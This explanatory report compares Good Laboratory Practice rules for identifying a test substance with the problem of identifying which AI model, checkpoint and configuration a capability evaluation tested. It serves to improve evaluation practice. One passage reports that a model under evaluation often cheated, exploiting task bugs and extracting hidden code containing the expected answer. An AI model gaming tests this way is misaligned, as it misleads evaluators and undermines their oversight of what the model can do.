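# Identifying the AI model under evaluation: test item characterization from Good Laboratory Practice to capability testing

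## What Good Laboratory Practice asks about the substance tested

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a quality system for laboratory and field studies of the safety of chemicals. Companies follow it when they test a drug, pesticide, cosmetic or food additive on animals, plants or cells and send the results to a regulator. Under GLP, the laboratory must characterize the test item, meaning the article being studied, in enough detail that a reader of the results can tell which material they describe. A similar need has arisen in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. A result is of little use unless people can tell which model produced it and in what state.

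The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of industrialised countries, first adopted its Principles of GLP in 1981. The current text dates from November 1997 and appears in the OECD's *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision Concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1998). The Principles govern how people plan, perform, record, archive and report a study. They do not prescribe the experiment, which the OECD covers in a separate collection of more than 160 Test Guidelines, or limit how harmful a product may be.

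The purpose is partly economic. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires a participating country to accept safety data that a laboratory in another participating country produced under the Principles and the Test Guidelines, though the accepting country may interpret the data as it likes. The OECD estimated in 2019 that avoiding duplicate testing and sharing work saves more than 309 million euros a year. The arrangement works only if a regulator can rely on a study when its staff have neither visited the laboratory nor seen the substance tested.

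The sponsor commissions the study and often supplies the test item. The study director, who works at the laboratory, controls the study and signs the final report. The test system is whatever receives the test item, such as a rat, a field of barley or a measuring instrument.

### The six rules

Section 6.2 of the OECD Principles sets out six rules on characterization in less than a page. First, the laboratory must identify the test item appropriately, for example by name, code, or CAS number (the Chemical Abstracts Service's registry number for a substance). For living material, it may use biological parameters.

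A name identifies a kind of substance, but the animals in a study receive material from a particular batch. For each study, the laboratory must therefore also know the batch number, purity, composition, concentration, or other characteristics that define each batch it used. A batch is a quantity made in one manufacturing cycle, so it can be expected to be uniform. Purity is the share of the material that consists of the named substance, and composition covers what the rest is. Composition matters even when purity is high, because the last hundredth of a per cent can be inert or highly poisonous.

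If the sponsor supplies the test item, the sponsor and the laboratory must agree on how to verify its identity. This keeps the laboratory from simply copying the label into its records, which matters because the sponsor usually knows far more about the material and has an interest in the result.

The laboratory must also know how stable the test item is, both in storage and under the conditions of the test. A compound that breaks down in light or at room temperature may have become a different mixture by the last week of dosing.

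The fifth rule concerns the vehicle, the carrier (such as oil or water) that laboratories mix with a substance to administer it. The laboratory must determine whether the test item is evenly spread through the mixture, how much of it the mixture contains, and how long the mixture remains stable. If a powder settles to the bottom of the flask, two rats given equal volumes receive different doses, and the laboratory cannot detect this from a record of the pure powder. For field studies, where workers mix a pesticide in a tank just before spraying, separate laboratory experiments may supply these data.

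Finally, the laboratory must keep a sample of each batch for later analysis, except in short-term studies that use routine techniques. In its GLP FAQ, the OECD also applies this requirement to items that arrive ready to use. The sample allows someone to check years later what the animals received, including whether it contained an impurity that nobody thought to look for at the time. Laboratories have to keep the sample only for as long as its quality permits evaluation.

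Under section 9.2, the final report should identify the test item by code or name and give its characterization, including purity, stability and homogeneity. It should also state where the laboratory stores the samples, the raw data and the study plan. The OECD phrases all these requirements with "should", and national law makes them binding. The United Kingdom, for example, copied the six rules almost word for word into its GLP regulations, in a part titled *Test and Reference Items*.

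### Checking the delivery and reporting the gaps

OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Group on Good Laboratory Practice* (2018), number 19 in its GLP series, explains how a laboratory should carry out these rules. It distinguishes two easily confused activities. Characterization determines the test item's attributes and provides evidence that it suits the study. Identification is the narrower task of comparing the item received with what the supplier said it would send.

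Each container arrives with a certificate of analysis, in which the manufacturer or its laboratory lists the basic properties of the batch. Staff compare the certificate with the label and the information on the shipping container, then look at the material itself. If the certificate describes a white powder and the container holds a yellow paste, there has been a mistake, perhaps only a mix-up in the warehouse. A chemical analysis may follow. The laboratory can decide how extensive the checks should be, but it has to justify the choice and keep evidence of them, and it should not dose any animal before it has enough information to confirm the substance's identity.

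This procedure is weak because the label and the certificate generally come from the same source, so agreement between them shows little more than that the paperwork is consistent. The OECD partly addresses this problem. If the sponsor or a supplier did the characterization, the laboratory's management needs documented procedures for verifying the quality of that information, and the final report must state who did the characterization.

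A test item's stability is expressed as an expiry date or a retest date. If the laboratory stores the item correctly, it should stay within its specifications until the expiry date, after which nobody should use it. On a retest date, someone must examine the item again, and the study can continue if the item is still suitable.

The OECD expects the laboratory's management to assess the risks of each test item and to make its effort proportionate to them. The amount of information may vary with the nature of the item, the aim of the study and the stage of development, but every item must be what it is claimed to be and able to serve the purpose of the study.

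Missing or inadequate characterization of the test item counts as a deviation from the Principles. The study director must declare it in the compliance statement of the final report and describe its effect on the validity of the data. A gap still needs a justification when the data are difficult or impossible to collect. According to the OECD, a laboratory that did not determine the test item's homogeneity, concentration and stability in the vehicle must report a deviation, even if the test guideline it followed did not require those measurements.

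Under GLP, a missing fact about the test item does not by itself invalidate a study. The gap must be disclosed, and a named person must explain how it affects the conclusion. The rule is sensible but not strict, because the person who assesses the effect also ran the study. However, quality assurance staff who take no part in the study inspect the final report.

### A weedkiller and its impurity

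The herbicide 2,4,5-T illustrates why laboratories need to characterize the substance they test. American foresters and farmers used it against woody plants, and the United States military sprayed it in Vietnam. In the early 1960s the National Cancer Institute hired a contractor, Bionetics Research Laboratories, to screen pesticides and industrial chemicals for whether they caused cancer and birth defects. The project used about 20,000 animals and cost some 3.5 million dollars, according to Steinfeld (1970) in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Dr. Jesse Steinfeld, Surgeon General*.

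2,4,5-T stood out among the compounds in the screen. Pregnant mice that received 113 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day while their embryos' organs were forming had more offspring with cleft palates and cystic kidneys than untreated mice. The first sign of this effect came in June 1966. The institute asked for a repeat, and by Steinfeld's chronology the contractor found the effect in a second strain of mice that November, in mice that took the chemical by mouth in January 1968, and in yet another strain that May. A positive result in rats followed. But the mice in all of these experiments received 2,4,5-T of similar purity, so repeating the experiments could not show whether the chemical itself or an impurity caused the defects.

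The material contained TCDD, one of the dioxins, which can form when manufacturers heat chlorinated phenols. Wilson (1971), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on 2,4,5-T*, gave the amount as 27 ± 8 parts per million, or 0.0027 per cent. A certificate showing 99.99 per cent purity would have been consistent with that amount.

Such a trace could still matter because TCDD is so potent. Steinfeld told the senators that it caused malformations in mice at doses 10,000 to 30,000 times smaller than 2,4,5-T did. At 27 parts per million, the Bionetics mice's dose of 113 milligrams of the herbicide contained about 0.003 milligrams of TCDD. Scientists at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences later injected mice with TCDD alone, at 0.001 or 0.003 milligrams per kilogram a day, and some of the offspring had cleft palates. The impurity could therefore have caused at least part of the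 reported harm on its own.

Manufacturers pointed out that the 2,4,5-T then on the market was purer than the material Bionetics had tested, and they pressed for new experiments. Dow Chemical supplied the samples. The new tests began in January 1970 and ended by 10 April. They showed that the dioxin and the 2,4,5-T then being made each caused birth defects in mice. Absolutely pure 2,4,5-T was not available, so its effect could only be inferred. On 15 April the government announced that it was suspending liquid products for use around the home and on lakes, ponds and ditch banks, and that it planned to end all use on food crops.

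A year later Wilson and the rest of a committee advising the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the tests of purer samples, most of which contained half a part per million of TCDD or less. At doses of 100 milligrams per kilogram and above, these samples caused cleft palates at a low but consistent rate in three strains of mice. In rats, rabbits, sheep and rhesus monkeys, the committee found little or no harm to the embryo at doses that did not also poison the mother, although the monkey study was small and still under way. In hamsters, the share of offspring with malformations rose from 1.8 per cent when the herbicide contained little or no detectable dioxin to 7.6 per cent when it contained 2.9 or 45 parts per million.

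The Bionetics study therefore turned out to be right about the kind of effect the herbicide had in mice, but it had not been able to establish that effect, and the committee no longer accepted its results as valid evidence about the herbicide. Researchers had to repeat the work with material of known composition before anyone could know what the first study had measured.

In one of the later experiments, Bionetics injected mice with 100 milligrams per kilogram of 2,4,5-T from two manufacturers, Dow and Hercules. Both samples contained less than 0.5 parts per million of TCDD. Cleft palates occurred in 27 of 243 offspring (11.1 per cent) with the Dow sample and 3 of 235 (1.3 per cent) with the Hercules sample. Some of the difference may be chance, since littermates resemble one another and the raw counts therefore overstate the number of independent observations. Even so, it would be rash to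 treat the two samples as interchangeable just because they had the same name and met the same limit on one known impurity.

### The wrong molecule under the right name

The 2,4,5-T was the intended substance with something else mixed in, but some chemists who bought the cancer drug bosutinib for research around 2011 received a different compound. Levinson and Boxer (2012) report in *Structural and Spectroscopic Analysis of the Kinase Inhibitor Bosutinib and an Isomer* that they discovered the problem while using X-rays to determine how the drug sits in its target, a protein called Abl. The resulting map showed nothing where one of the drug's chlorine atoms should have been.

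They compared their material with bosutinib from a second supplier. Mass spectrometry, which weighs molecules, gave the expected mass for both because the two compounds are isomers, made of the same atoms in a different arrangement. Two chlorine atoms and a methoxy group are in different positions on one ring. Nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique sensitive to the surroundings of each atom, distinguished the compounds. Only the second supplier's product matched the spectrum that the drug's developers had published.

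Richards, in *Bogus Isomer Vendors Identified*, reported that the original supplier had published a list of 17 companies known to have sold the wrong isomer. Levinson and Boxer suspected that a structure another research group had deposited in a public database was of the wrong compound. In its entry, the group had attributed the misplaced chlorine to radiation damage.

An identity check is useful only if it can distinguish the right item from those likely to be mistaken for it. Here, even an accurate measurement of mass could not distinguish the drug from its isomer. The two compounds also bound to the Abl protein in almost the same position, so an experiment on binding position alone could have failed to distinguish them. However, the drug's fluorescence rose about tenfold when it bound to the protein, while the isomer's rose about five hundredfold.

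### The vocabulary of AI models

The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models, which are computer systems that produce text. They process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps, and the randomness means the same question can lead to different answers.

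A model's computation depends on its architecture, which is the fixed layout of the calculation, and on its weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts its training text well. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and every round of training changes the weights. Developers save copies of the weights during this process, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints from the same project can have the same name but differ in what they can do and which requests they refuse.

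Users seldom interact with a model's weights alone. The company that runs the model commonly places a system prompt before the user's words. This is a standing instruction that may assign the model a role, list its tools or forbid certain topics. The user may never see it, though the model processes it along with everything else.

For longer jobs the model also needs a scaffold, a separate program that some evaluators call a harness. A language model can only output tokens, so when those tokens spell out a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the result to the model as text. The scaffold also manages the tools, selects what the model still sees from earlier steps, and calls the model repeatedly until the job is done or the budget runs out.

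A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would enable serious harm. Evaluators might have it break into a deliberately vulnerable computer network, or find the fault in a procedure for growing a virus. They give the model a set of such problems and report the share it solves, often so that a developer or a government can decide whether the model is safe to release and with what protections. AI researchers sometimes call one of these problems a "test item", but this report calls it a task and uses "test item" in the GLP sense, to mean the thing under study. If a score is published with only the model's name, readers cannot tell which checkpoint the evaluators ran, or which system prompt and scaffold they used.

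## What counts as the test item when the subject is an AI model

A toxicologist can usually identify the test item as the material in the container. An AI model has no such obvious boundary. Its weights are stored in files that do nothing until someone loads them into software, and a system prompt, filters and perhaps a scaffold also shape the answer a user sees. An evaluator has to decide which of these are part of the test item and which are part of the laboratory's test setup.

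### Four places to draw the boundary

The narrowest choice of test item is the model's weights and architecture. These are what a thief would copy, or what anyone could download if the developer published the files.

A served model is the weights plus everything else the provider uses to answer requests, including software, default settings and safeguards. Programmers access it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may accept only shorter inputs or run the weights at lower numerical precision.

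A deployed product is what the public uses, such as a chatbot app with its own system prompt, web search and rules about who can have an account. An agent is a model inside a scaffold that lets it run commands and carry out long tasks. These categories overlap because some companies sell agents as products.

The boundary of the test item depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support. "Someone who stole this model could use it to design a pathogen" is a claim about the weights. The same claim about a paying customer concerns the served model, including its safeguards. A claim about what schoolchildren might get out of an app concerns the product, and a claim that AI could run a research project unattended concerns an agent. Evidence about one does not automatically transfer to another. For example, a chatbot's refusal to answer any question about explosives is little evidence of what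 a thief could do with its weights after removing the filters.

The International Network, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, tells evaluators to decide the purpose of an evaluation before they choose anything else. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It set out to assess whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

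Both questions concern AI used by Anthropic's own researchers. METR had ten business days of API access for its capability tests and used five tasks. It therefore had to infer what the agents Anthropic's staff use can do from the agents it could build itself, and it called the evaluation preliminary.

Published results often blur the boundary between a model and its scaffold. METR's time horizons express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR tries each new model on a small set of tasks and then chooses a scaffold for it, ranging from a simple loop called ReAct to commercial programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR defines the measure in terms of agents but labels the results with model names.

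### GLP attributes and their counterparts

The table matches the information GLP requires about a test item with the nearest equivalent for an AI model. "Weak" means a laboratory trying to follow the GLP rule literally would miss something important or could not comply at all.

| GLP attribute | Nearest AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Name, code or registry number | Model name and version label | Weak: a provider can point the same name at different weights |
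| Batch number | Checkpoint | Good: exact copies of a checkpoint are identical |
| Purity | Share of requests that the named model itself answered | Weak: relevant only if the provider sometimes substitutes another model |
| Composition | Architecture, weights and training data | Weak: these do not reveal what the model can do |
| Concentration or dose | Amount of reasoning, attempts and tokens allowed | Weak: these change what the model does, not how much of it something else receives |
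| Biological activity | Score on a few reference tasks | Fair |
| Stability in storage | Intact weight files | Good: files do not decay like chemicals |
| Stability under test conditions | Same served model from the first run to the last | Good, but outsiders can seldom see a change |
| Vehicle | Serving software, system prompt and scaffold | Weak: a vehicle should be inert |
| Homogeneity in the vehicle | Same weights and settings behind every request | Fair |
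| Expiry or retest date | Date on which the provider withdraws or replaces a version | Weak: a business decision sets the date |
| Certificate of analysis | System card, the developer's published report on a model | Fair: it too comes from the supplier |
| Retained sample | Archived weights and the software to run them | Good in principle, but often only the developer has them |
| Test system | Tasks and the computers on which the model attempts them | Weak: the model responds, not the test system |

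Matching the vehicle to the scaffold is probably the most misleading of these comparisons. Toxicologists choose a vehicle that does little by itself, and they check this by giving a control group the vehicle alone. A scaffold does nothing without a model, so there is no equivalent control. The scaffold is also not meant to be inert, since it may be the reason the model succeeds.

Composition fails for a different reason. A chemist can predict much of a substance's behavior from its composition, but a developer who knows a model's weights exactly still has to run the model to learn whether it can find a flaw in a web server.

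### Test items that resemble a model more closely

The OECD has guidance for test items that do not fit the ordinary rules, and several of these are better comparisons for an AI model than a pure chemical is. Plant extracts and complex reaction products may have too many constituents, or vary too much, for a laboratory to identify them by listing their ingredients. Regulators call these UVCBs (substances of unknown or variable composition, complex reaction products or biological materials). The OECD lets a laboratory define them by how they were made or where they came from.

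METR reasoned similarly about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had previously concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain risks, including the automation of AI research. It extended that conclusion to the new model partly because it saw no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or means of acting. METR also measured the new model directly and found a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

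A test item can be defined by the process that produced it if that process reliably gives a similar product. The maker of a plant extract can analyse many lots to check this. Developers rarely train the same large model twice, so there are rarely repeat runs to compare, and an outside evaluator mostly has to rely on the developer's account of the training. The training process is useful as part of a model's description, but it is a poor substitute for identifying the checkpoint.

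Identifying a living test item can require knowing its ancestry. For a cell line, the OECD suggests confirming the passage number, which is how many times the cells have been moved to a fresh culture. Cells can change over successive passages, so those in two flasks with the same label may behave differently. A model checkpoint similarly comes from a particular point in a sequence of training rounds. For a genetically modified organism, the description may include the host species, the inserted genetic material, the resulting trait and the developer's name. For a model retrained from another company's published weights, the equivalent record would give the original model, the data added, the behaviour the retraining aimed at and who did it.

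The OECD expects the study director to be able to show that the item tested is the one specified in the study plan, even when the item is in early development and the laboratory may know little about it. A developer still adjusting a model before release could meet this standard without a finished description of the model, provided it can identify the checkpoint the evaluators received.

Radioactively labelled compounds are generally unstable, and chemists do not normally know exactly how unstable. Laboratories therefore cannot set a retest date, so the OECD asks them to check the compound's radiochemical purity at the start of the study. The International Network recommends a similar check for models, because a provider may serve a model in a degraded state without announcing it. It advises evaluators to run a small set of tasks first, compare the results with published scores and investigate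 any large discrepancy.

If a laboratory tests only a component of a medical device, the OECD guidance also calls for information on the full device where possible. If a supplier delivers a substance already mixed into a preparation, the OECD asks for data on the active ingredient as well. An evaluator who follows the same practice would describe the intended product when testing a set of weights, and identify the weights when testing a product.

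### Which side responds

In a feeding study, the test item is a substance given to animals such as rats. The same dose may make some animals ill and leave others healthy, and toxicologists attribute this variation to the animals because they have taken care to make the substance uniform. In most AI evaluations, the model is the test item and also produces the response. It may respond differently when given the same task again, and the evaluator can't attribute the difference to a separate test subject.

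In METR's data on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The consistent successes and failures come from differences between tasks, while the mixed results come from variation in the agent or in how the provider ran the model.

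Statistical methods can partly separate these sources. NIST, the US government's standards institute, did so with 22 models on three benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and estimated how difficult each question was. In announcing the work, NIST warned that common analyses may conflate different notions of a system's performance. For instance, the average over one fixed set of questions differs from the average expected over all questions of that type. Even with perfect separation, the model's own variability is still a property of the test item, and the evaluator has to report it.

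GLP also covers studies in which the test item itself responds. In a melting point measurement, for example, the instrument supplies heat and the substance melts. An AI evaluation is closer to this than to a rat study, in which the animal responds to the item. However, a chemist can identify a substance with one method and measure its melting point with another. An evaluator without access to the weights has to both identify and test the model by giving it inputs and reading its outputs.

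Human uplift studies are the exception. They measure whether people do a task better with an AI model than with what they already have, such as an internet search. The participants are the test system, and the model is something they receive, like a dose. Differences in skill between participants are a separate source of variation, and a comparison group makes sense. NIST (2024) planned a similar pilot programme, ARIA, to study models and people as a combined system. The pilot's report (NIST, 2025) drew on tests of the model, attempts by people to provoke failures, and field tests with ordinary users. In such studies, the deployed product is often the natural choice of test item, because it is what the participants see.

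### Telling the item from the instrument

A score may change because the model changed or because the way of measuring it did. METR's time horizons show how much a change in measurement can affect the result.

METR gives an agent a set of tasks of known length, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. As METR (2026) sets out in a post on the modelling, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

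p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. A different reliability level gives a different headline from the same runs. For Claude Opus 4.5, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

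In January 2026 METR changed its measuring instrument (METR, 2026). It enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation software, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes (the 4 hours 49 minutes above) to 320. The old tasks on the new software gave 270 minutes, so the rise came with the new tasks. All three estimates lie well within the uncertainty interval for the 320-minute estimate, which runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

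The figures for other models changed more. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the figure for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Someone who took GPT-5's two figures from different charts and didn't notice that the suite had changed might conclude that OpenAI had improved the model by half. METR attributed the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

The software change is harder to classify because it changed the instrument if the claim concerns the model's weights, but the test item if the claim concerns the agent. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old tasks under Vivaria, which METR took as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

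A change in analysis alone can also change the result. In March 2026 METR removed a term that had wrongly flattened its curves, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent. METR also found that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when it excluded publicly available tasks. If Anthropic had trained the model on those tasks, the gap would reflect a property of the test item. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks had a large effect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which changed the instrument again. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

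METR (2026) estimated three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated often, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding them left no data for several of the informative long tasks and gave a highly uncertain 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement.

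The instrument is only partly responsible for this. The tendency to cheat belongs to the model, while the bugs are in the tasks and the scoring rule is METR's. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A record of the exact checkpoint would not have shown which of the three figures to use. The test item was also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI gave METR access to both the final checkpoint and what METR calls a "railfree" version, and METR's post reports all three estimates under the single name GPT-5.6 Sol.

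### The argument for pinning

Pinning means fixing and recording both the weights and the configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes the output. A score comes from a particular configuration, which the model's name does not identify, and changing the configuration can alter a safety decision. A score reported without its configuration therefore cannot support that decision.

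A model's score almost certainly depends on the configuration used to test it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with one scaffold and 62.7 per cent with another, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But the size of the effect varies widely. On METR's new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes under Vivaria and 57 under Inspect. A detail missing from the record may therefore matter a great deal or not at all, and a reader usually cannot tell which from the score.

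The evidence that configurations can change safety decisions is less direct. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of long professional tasks, on which the best model scored 12 per cent. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reported in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that Claude Opus 5.5 came first, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second and GPT-6 Astra third. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the benchmark, said that safety filters had held back Opus 5.5 and Astra. Astra came first when cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where the filters intervened, were excluded.

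Carbon led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributed to looser filters. An official who ranked the models by their biology scores might therefore decide that Carbon's weights needed the tightest protection against theft, although the other models' weights might be just as capable. A configuration could plausibly distort a safety decision in this way, but this case doesn't demonstrate it. Leaving out three fields doesn't show how the models would score in them with the filters off, and nobody made a safety decision from this ranking.

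However, evaluators can still reach a decision when a score is very uncertain, if other evidence supports it. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 because of differences in scoring, not configuration. METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

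The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. A change of configuration can alter a decision, but it would not necessarily alter this one. If a model fails nearly every task in any configuration that a competent evaluator would try, a reader does not need to know which one produced the published figure. The argument needs a further premise, that the reader cannot rule out a result on the other side of the decision threshold. This premise is most likely to hold when a score is near the threshold and the report gives few details. *Evaluation Cards*, a paper that collects 101,843 results, finds that leaderboards, papers and company posts often omit fields that readers need to interpret a score.

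### What the weights could do in anyone's hands

One objection to pinning is that the danger depends on what the weights could do, so the settings one laboratory used on one occasion matter little. Anyone who holds public or stolen weights can choose any prompt, remove the filters, build a better scaffold or train the model further.

Some claims about a model concern the most that someone could get out of its weights, which is the highest true success rate the weights would reach in any configuration that person could build. An accurate measurement of one configuration gives a lower bound on this maximum, which may be far higher. If the weights are public, the possible configurations include further training, so no evaluator could try them all.

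Records of the configuration matter more when a model fails a test than when it succeeds. If an evaluator sees a model break into a well-defended test network, then some configuration can do it, even if the settings were poorly recorded. If the model fails, the finding depends on what the evaluator tried. The International Network points out that a model's poor performance with one prompt is little evidence of what it could do with a suitable one. To support a claim that the weights lack an ability, an evaluator needs a list of serious attempts to bring it out, including the configuration used in each.

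A success still has to be genuine. GPT-5.6 Sol's stolen answers show some skill at finding hidden files, but they don't show that it could do the work the task was meant to measure. Poor records can also make a result hard to attribute, as they did with the birth defects in the Bionetics mice. An agent's successful attack shows that its model, scaffold and tools can together carry one out, but it may take further tests to learn whether another model in the same scaffold would have done as well.

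Not knowing exactly what was tested may not matter much for a precautionary decision, because a developer that sees one real success can restrict everything under the model's name and work out the cause later. To remove a restriction, the developer needs evidence that the model lacks the capability, and so needs to know much more about what it tested. Repeated runs provide only limited evidence of this. METR runs each task six times. If all six runs fail and are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 39 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and that bound applies only to the configuration METR ran.

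## Names, version labels and file hashes

An evaluator can identify a model by the name on a chatbot's menu, by a label in the provider's catalogue, or by a hash of the weight files. The provider can change the model behind a name at any time. Changing the weight files also changes their hash, but outsiders need the files to compute it.

### Product names and aliases

A product name does very little to identify which version of a model was tested. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API. The name stayed the same, so "GPT-5.5 Instant, tested in May 2026" could describe either version.

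A name can also cover a family of models. OpenAI's *Models* catalogue, as of August 2026, has separate entries for GPT-5, GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5-Codex. ChatGPT used GPT-5 Chat, while `gpt-5` was a reasoning model for coding and agents. Two people could therefore publish results for "GPT-5" after testing different models, one through the app and the other through the API.

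An alias is a model name used in API requests that the provider may point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* has five entries for the alias `chat-latest` between 5 May and 7 October 2026. OpenAI also changed the rule for what the alias points to. In June it was the latest Instant model in ChatGPT, and by August it was the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers.

Some aliases move well after a new version appears. On 15 December 2025 OpenAI released a new dated version of `gpt-realtime-mini`, a small voice model, but it did not point the undated name to that version until 13 January 2026. An evaluator who used the undated name on 1 January, assuming it meant the newest version, would have tested the October version. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases sooner, within a week of a release, according to the company's *The next generation of Claude Models*.

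Google offers aliases such as `gemini-flash-latest` and swaps the model behind them at every new release, which may be a preview or an experimental version. It gives two weeks' notice by email if the swap could stop customers' programs from working. But on the company's cloud platform, an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable model, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

### Snapshots and their limits

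A snapshot is a model version that a provider offers under a fixed label, usually a dated one. OpenAI tells developers that snapshots let them lock in a specific version so that performance and behaviour remain consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists the name `gpt-5.5` beside the dated `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has only the undated `gpt-6-astra` in its corresponding list, and OpenAI gives that as the default snapshot.

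Anthropic also stopped putting dates in its model IDs. The name `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. The name `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same form, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that it is a fixed snapshot, as are all the company's model IDs from the 4.6 generation on. A reader therefore cannot tell from a name's form whether it is an alias or a snapshot, and needs to know the provider's rule for that model at the time of the test.

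The same snapshot can have different names on different platforms. Anthropic's API uses `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, while Amazon's Bedrock service adds "anthropic." to the front and "-v1:0" to the end, and Google Cloud puts an @ sign before the date. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* stated in 2025 that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform, but the software around them could still differ.

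Anthropic now states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. It also says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Anthropic must therefore be using "configuration" in a narrower sense than an evaluator would, because safeguards and sampling can both affect a score.

Not all such changes are minor. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept both models' names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

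Google has a looser rule, telling developers only that stable models "usually don't change". It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, it announced that it was automatically routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An evaluator who ran the same script in September and mid-October would have tested two different models, perhaps without noticing. Google also routed requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

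On Google's cloud platform, by contrast, requests to a model return errors once it reaches its retirement date. These errors inconvenience businesses, but for an evaluator they are much safer than an automatic replacement.

A label that always refers to the same snapshot still identifies the model tested after OpenAI shuts that model down, but customers can no longer use it to repeat the test and check the result. OpenAI's *Deprecations* explains that models are no longer accessible through the API after shutdown. In July 2026, the company gave users of some older audio models six months' notice of a shutdown.

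### Checkpoint labels and repository commits

Developers also have their own labels for checkpoints, which might combine the name of a training run with the number of training steps completed. Such a label identifies one set of weights if the developer keeps good records and never reuses it. Outsiders can't verify the label, but it is still useful in a report because it helps the developer's staff find the right files later and can show whether two evaluators received the same checkpoint. METR published results for the final and "railfree" versions of GPT-5.6 Sol under one name, and such labels could have separated them.

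Developers who publish their weights often put them in an online repository managed by Git, a program that records versions of a set of files. Each recorded version is called a commit, and Git computes its ID from the contents of the files and some information about the commit. A branch name such as "main" usually points to the newest commit, so it works like an alias. A commit ID identifies one exact version of every file in the repository, although the owner may later delete that version.

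Git also includes the author, date, message and previous commit when it computes the commit ID. If the owner corrects a spelling mistake in the model's description, the next commit has a new ID even though the weights are the same. Someone who uploads identical files to another repository also gets a different ID. Two evaluators with different commit IDs may therefore have used the same weights, which they can check by comparing hashes of the weight files.

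### How a hash identifies a file

A hash function computes a short digest from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. It works as follows:

1. The software pads the file, adds a record of its original length, and cuts the result into blocks of 64 bytes.
2. It starts with eight fixed numbers of 32 bits each.
3. It mixes the first block into those numbers in 64 rounds of additions, bit rotations and logical operations, which gives eight new numbers.
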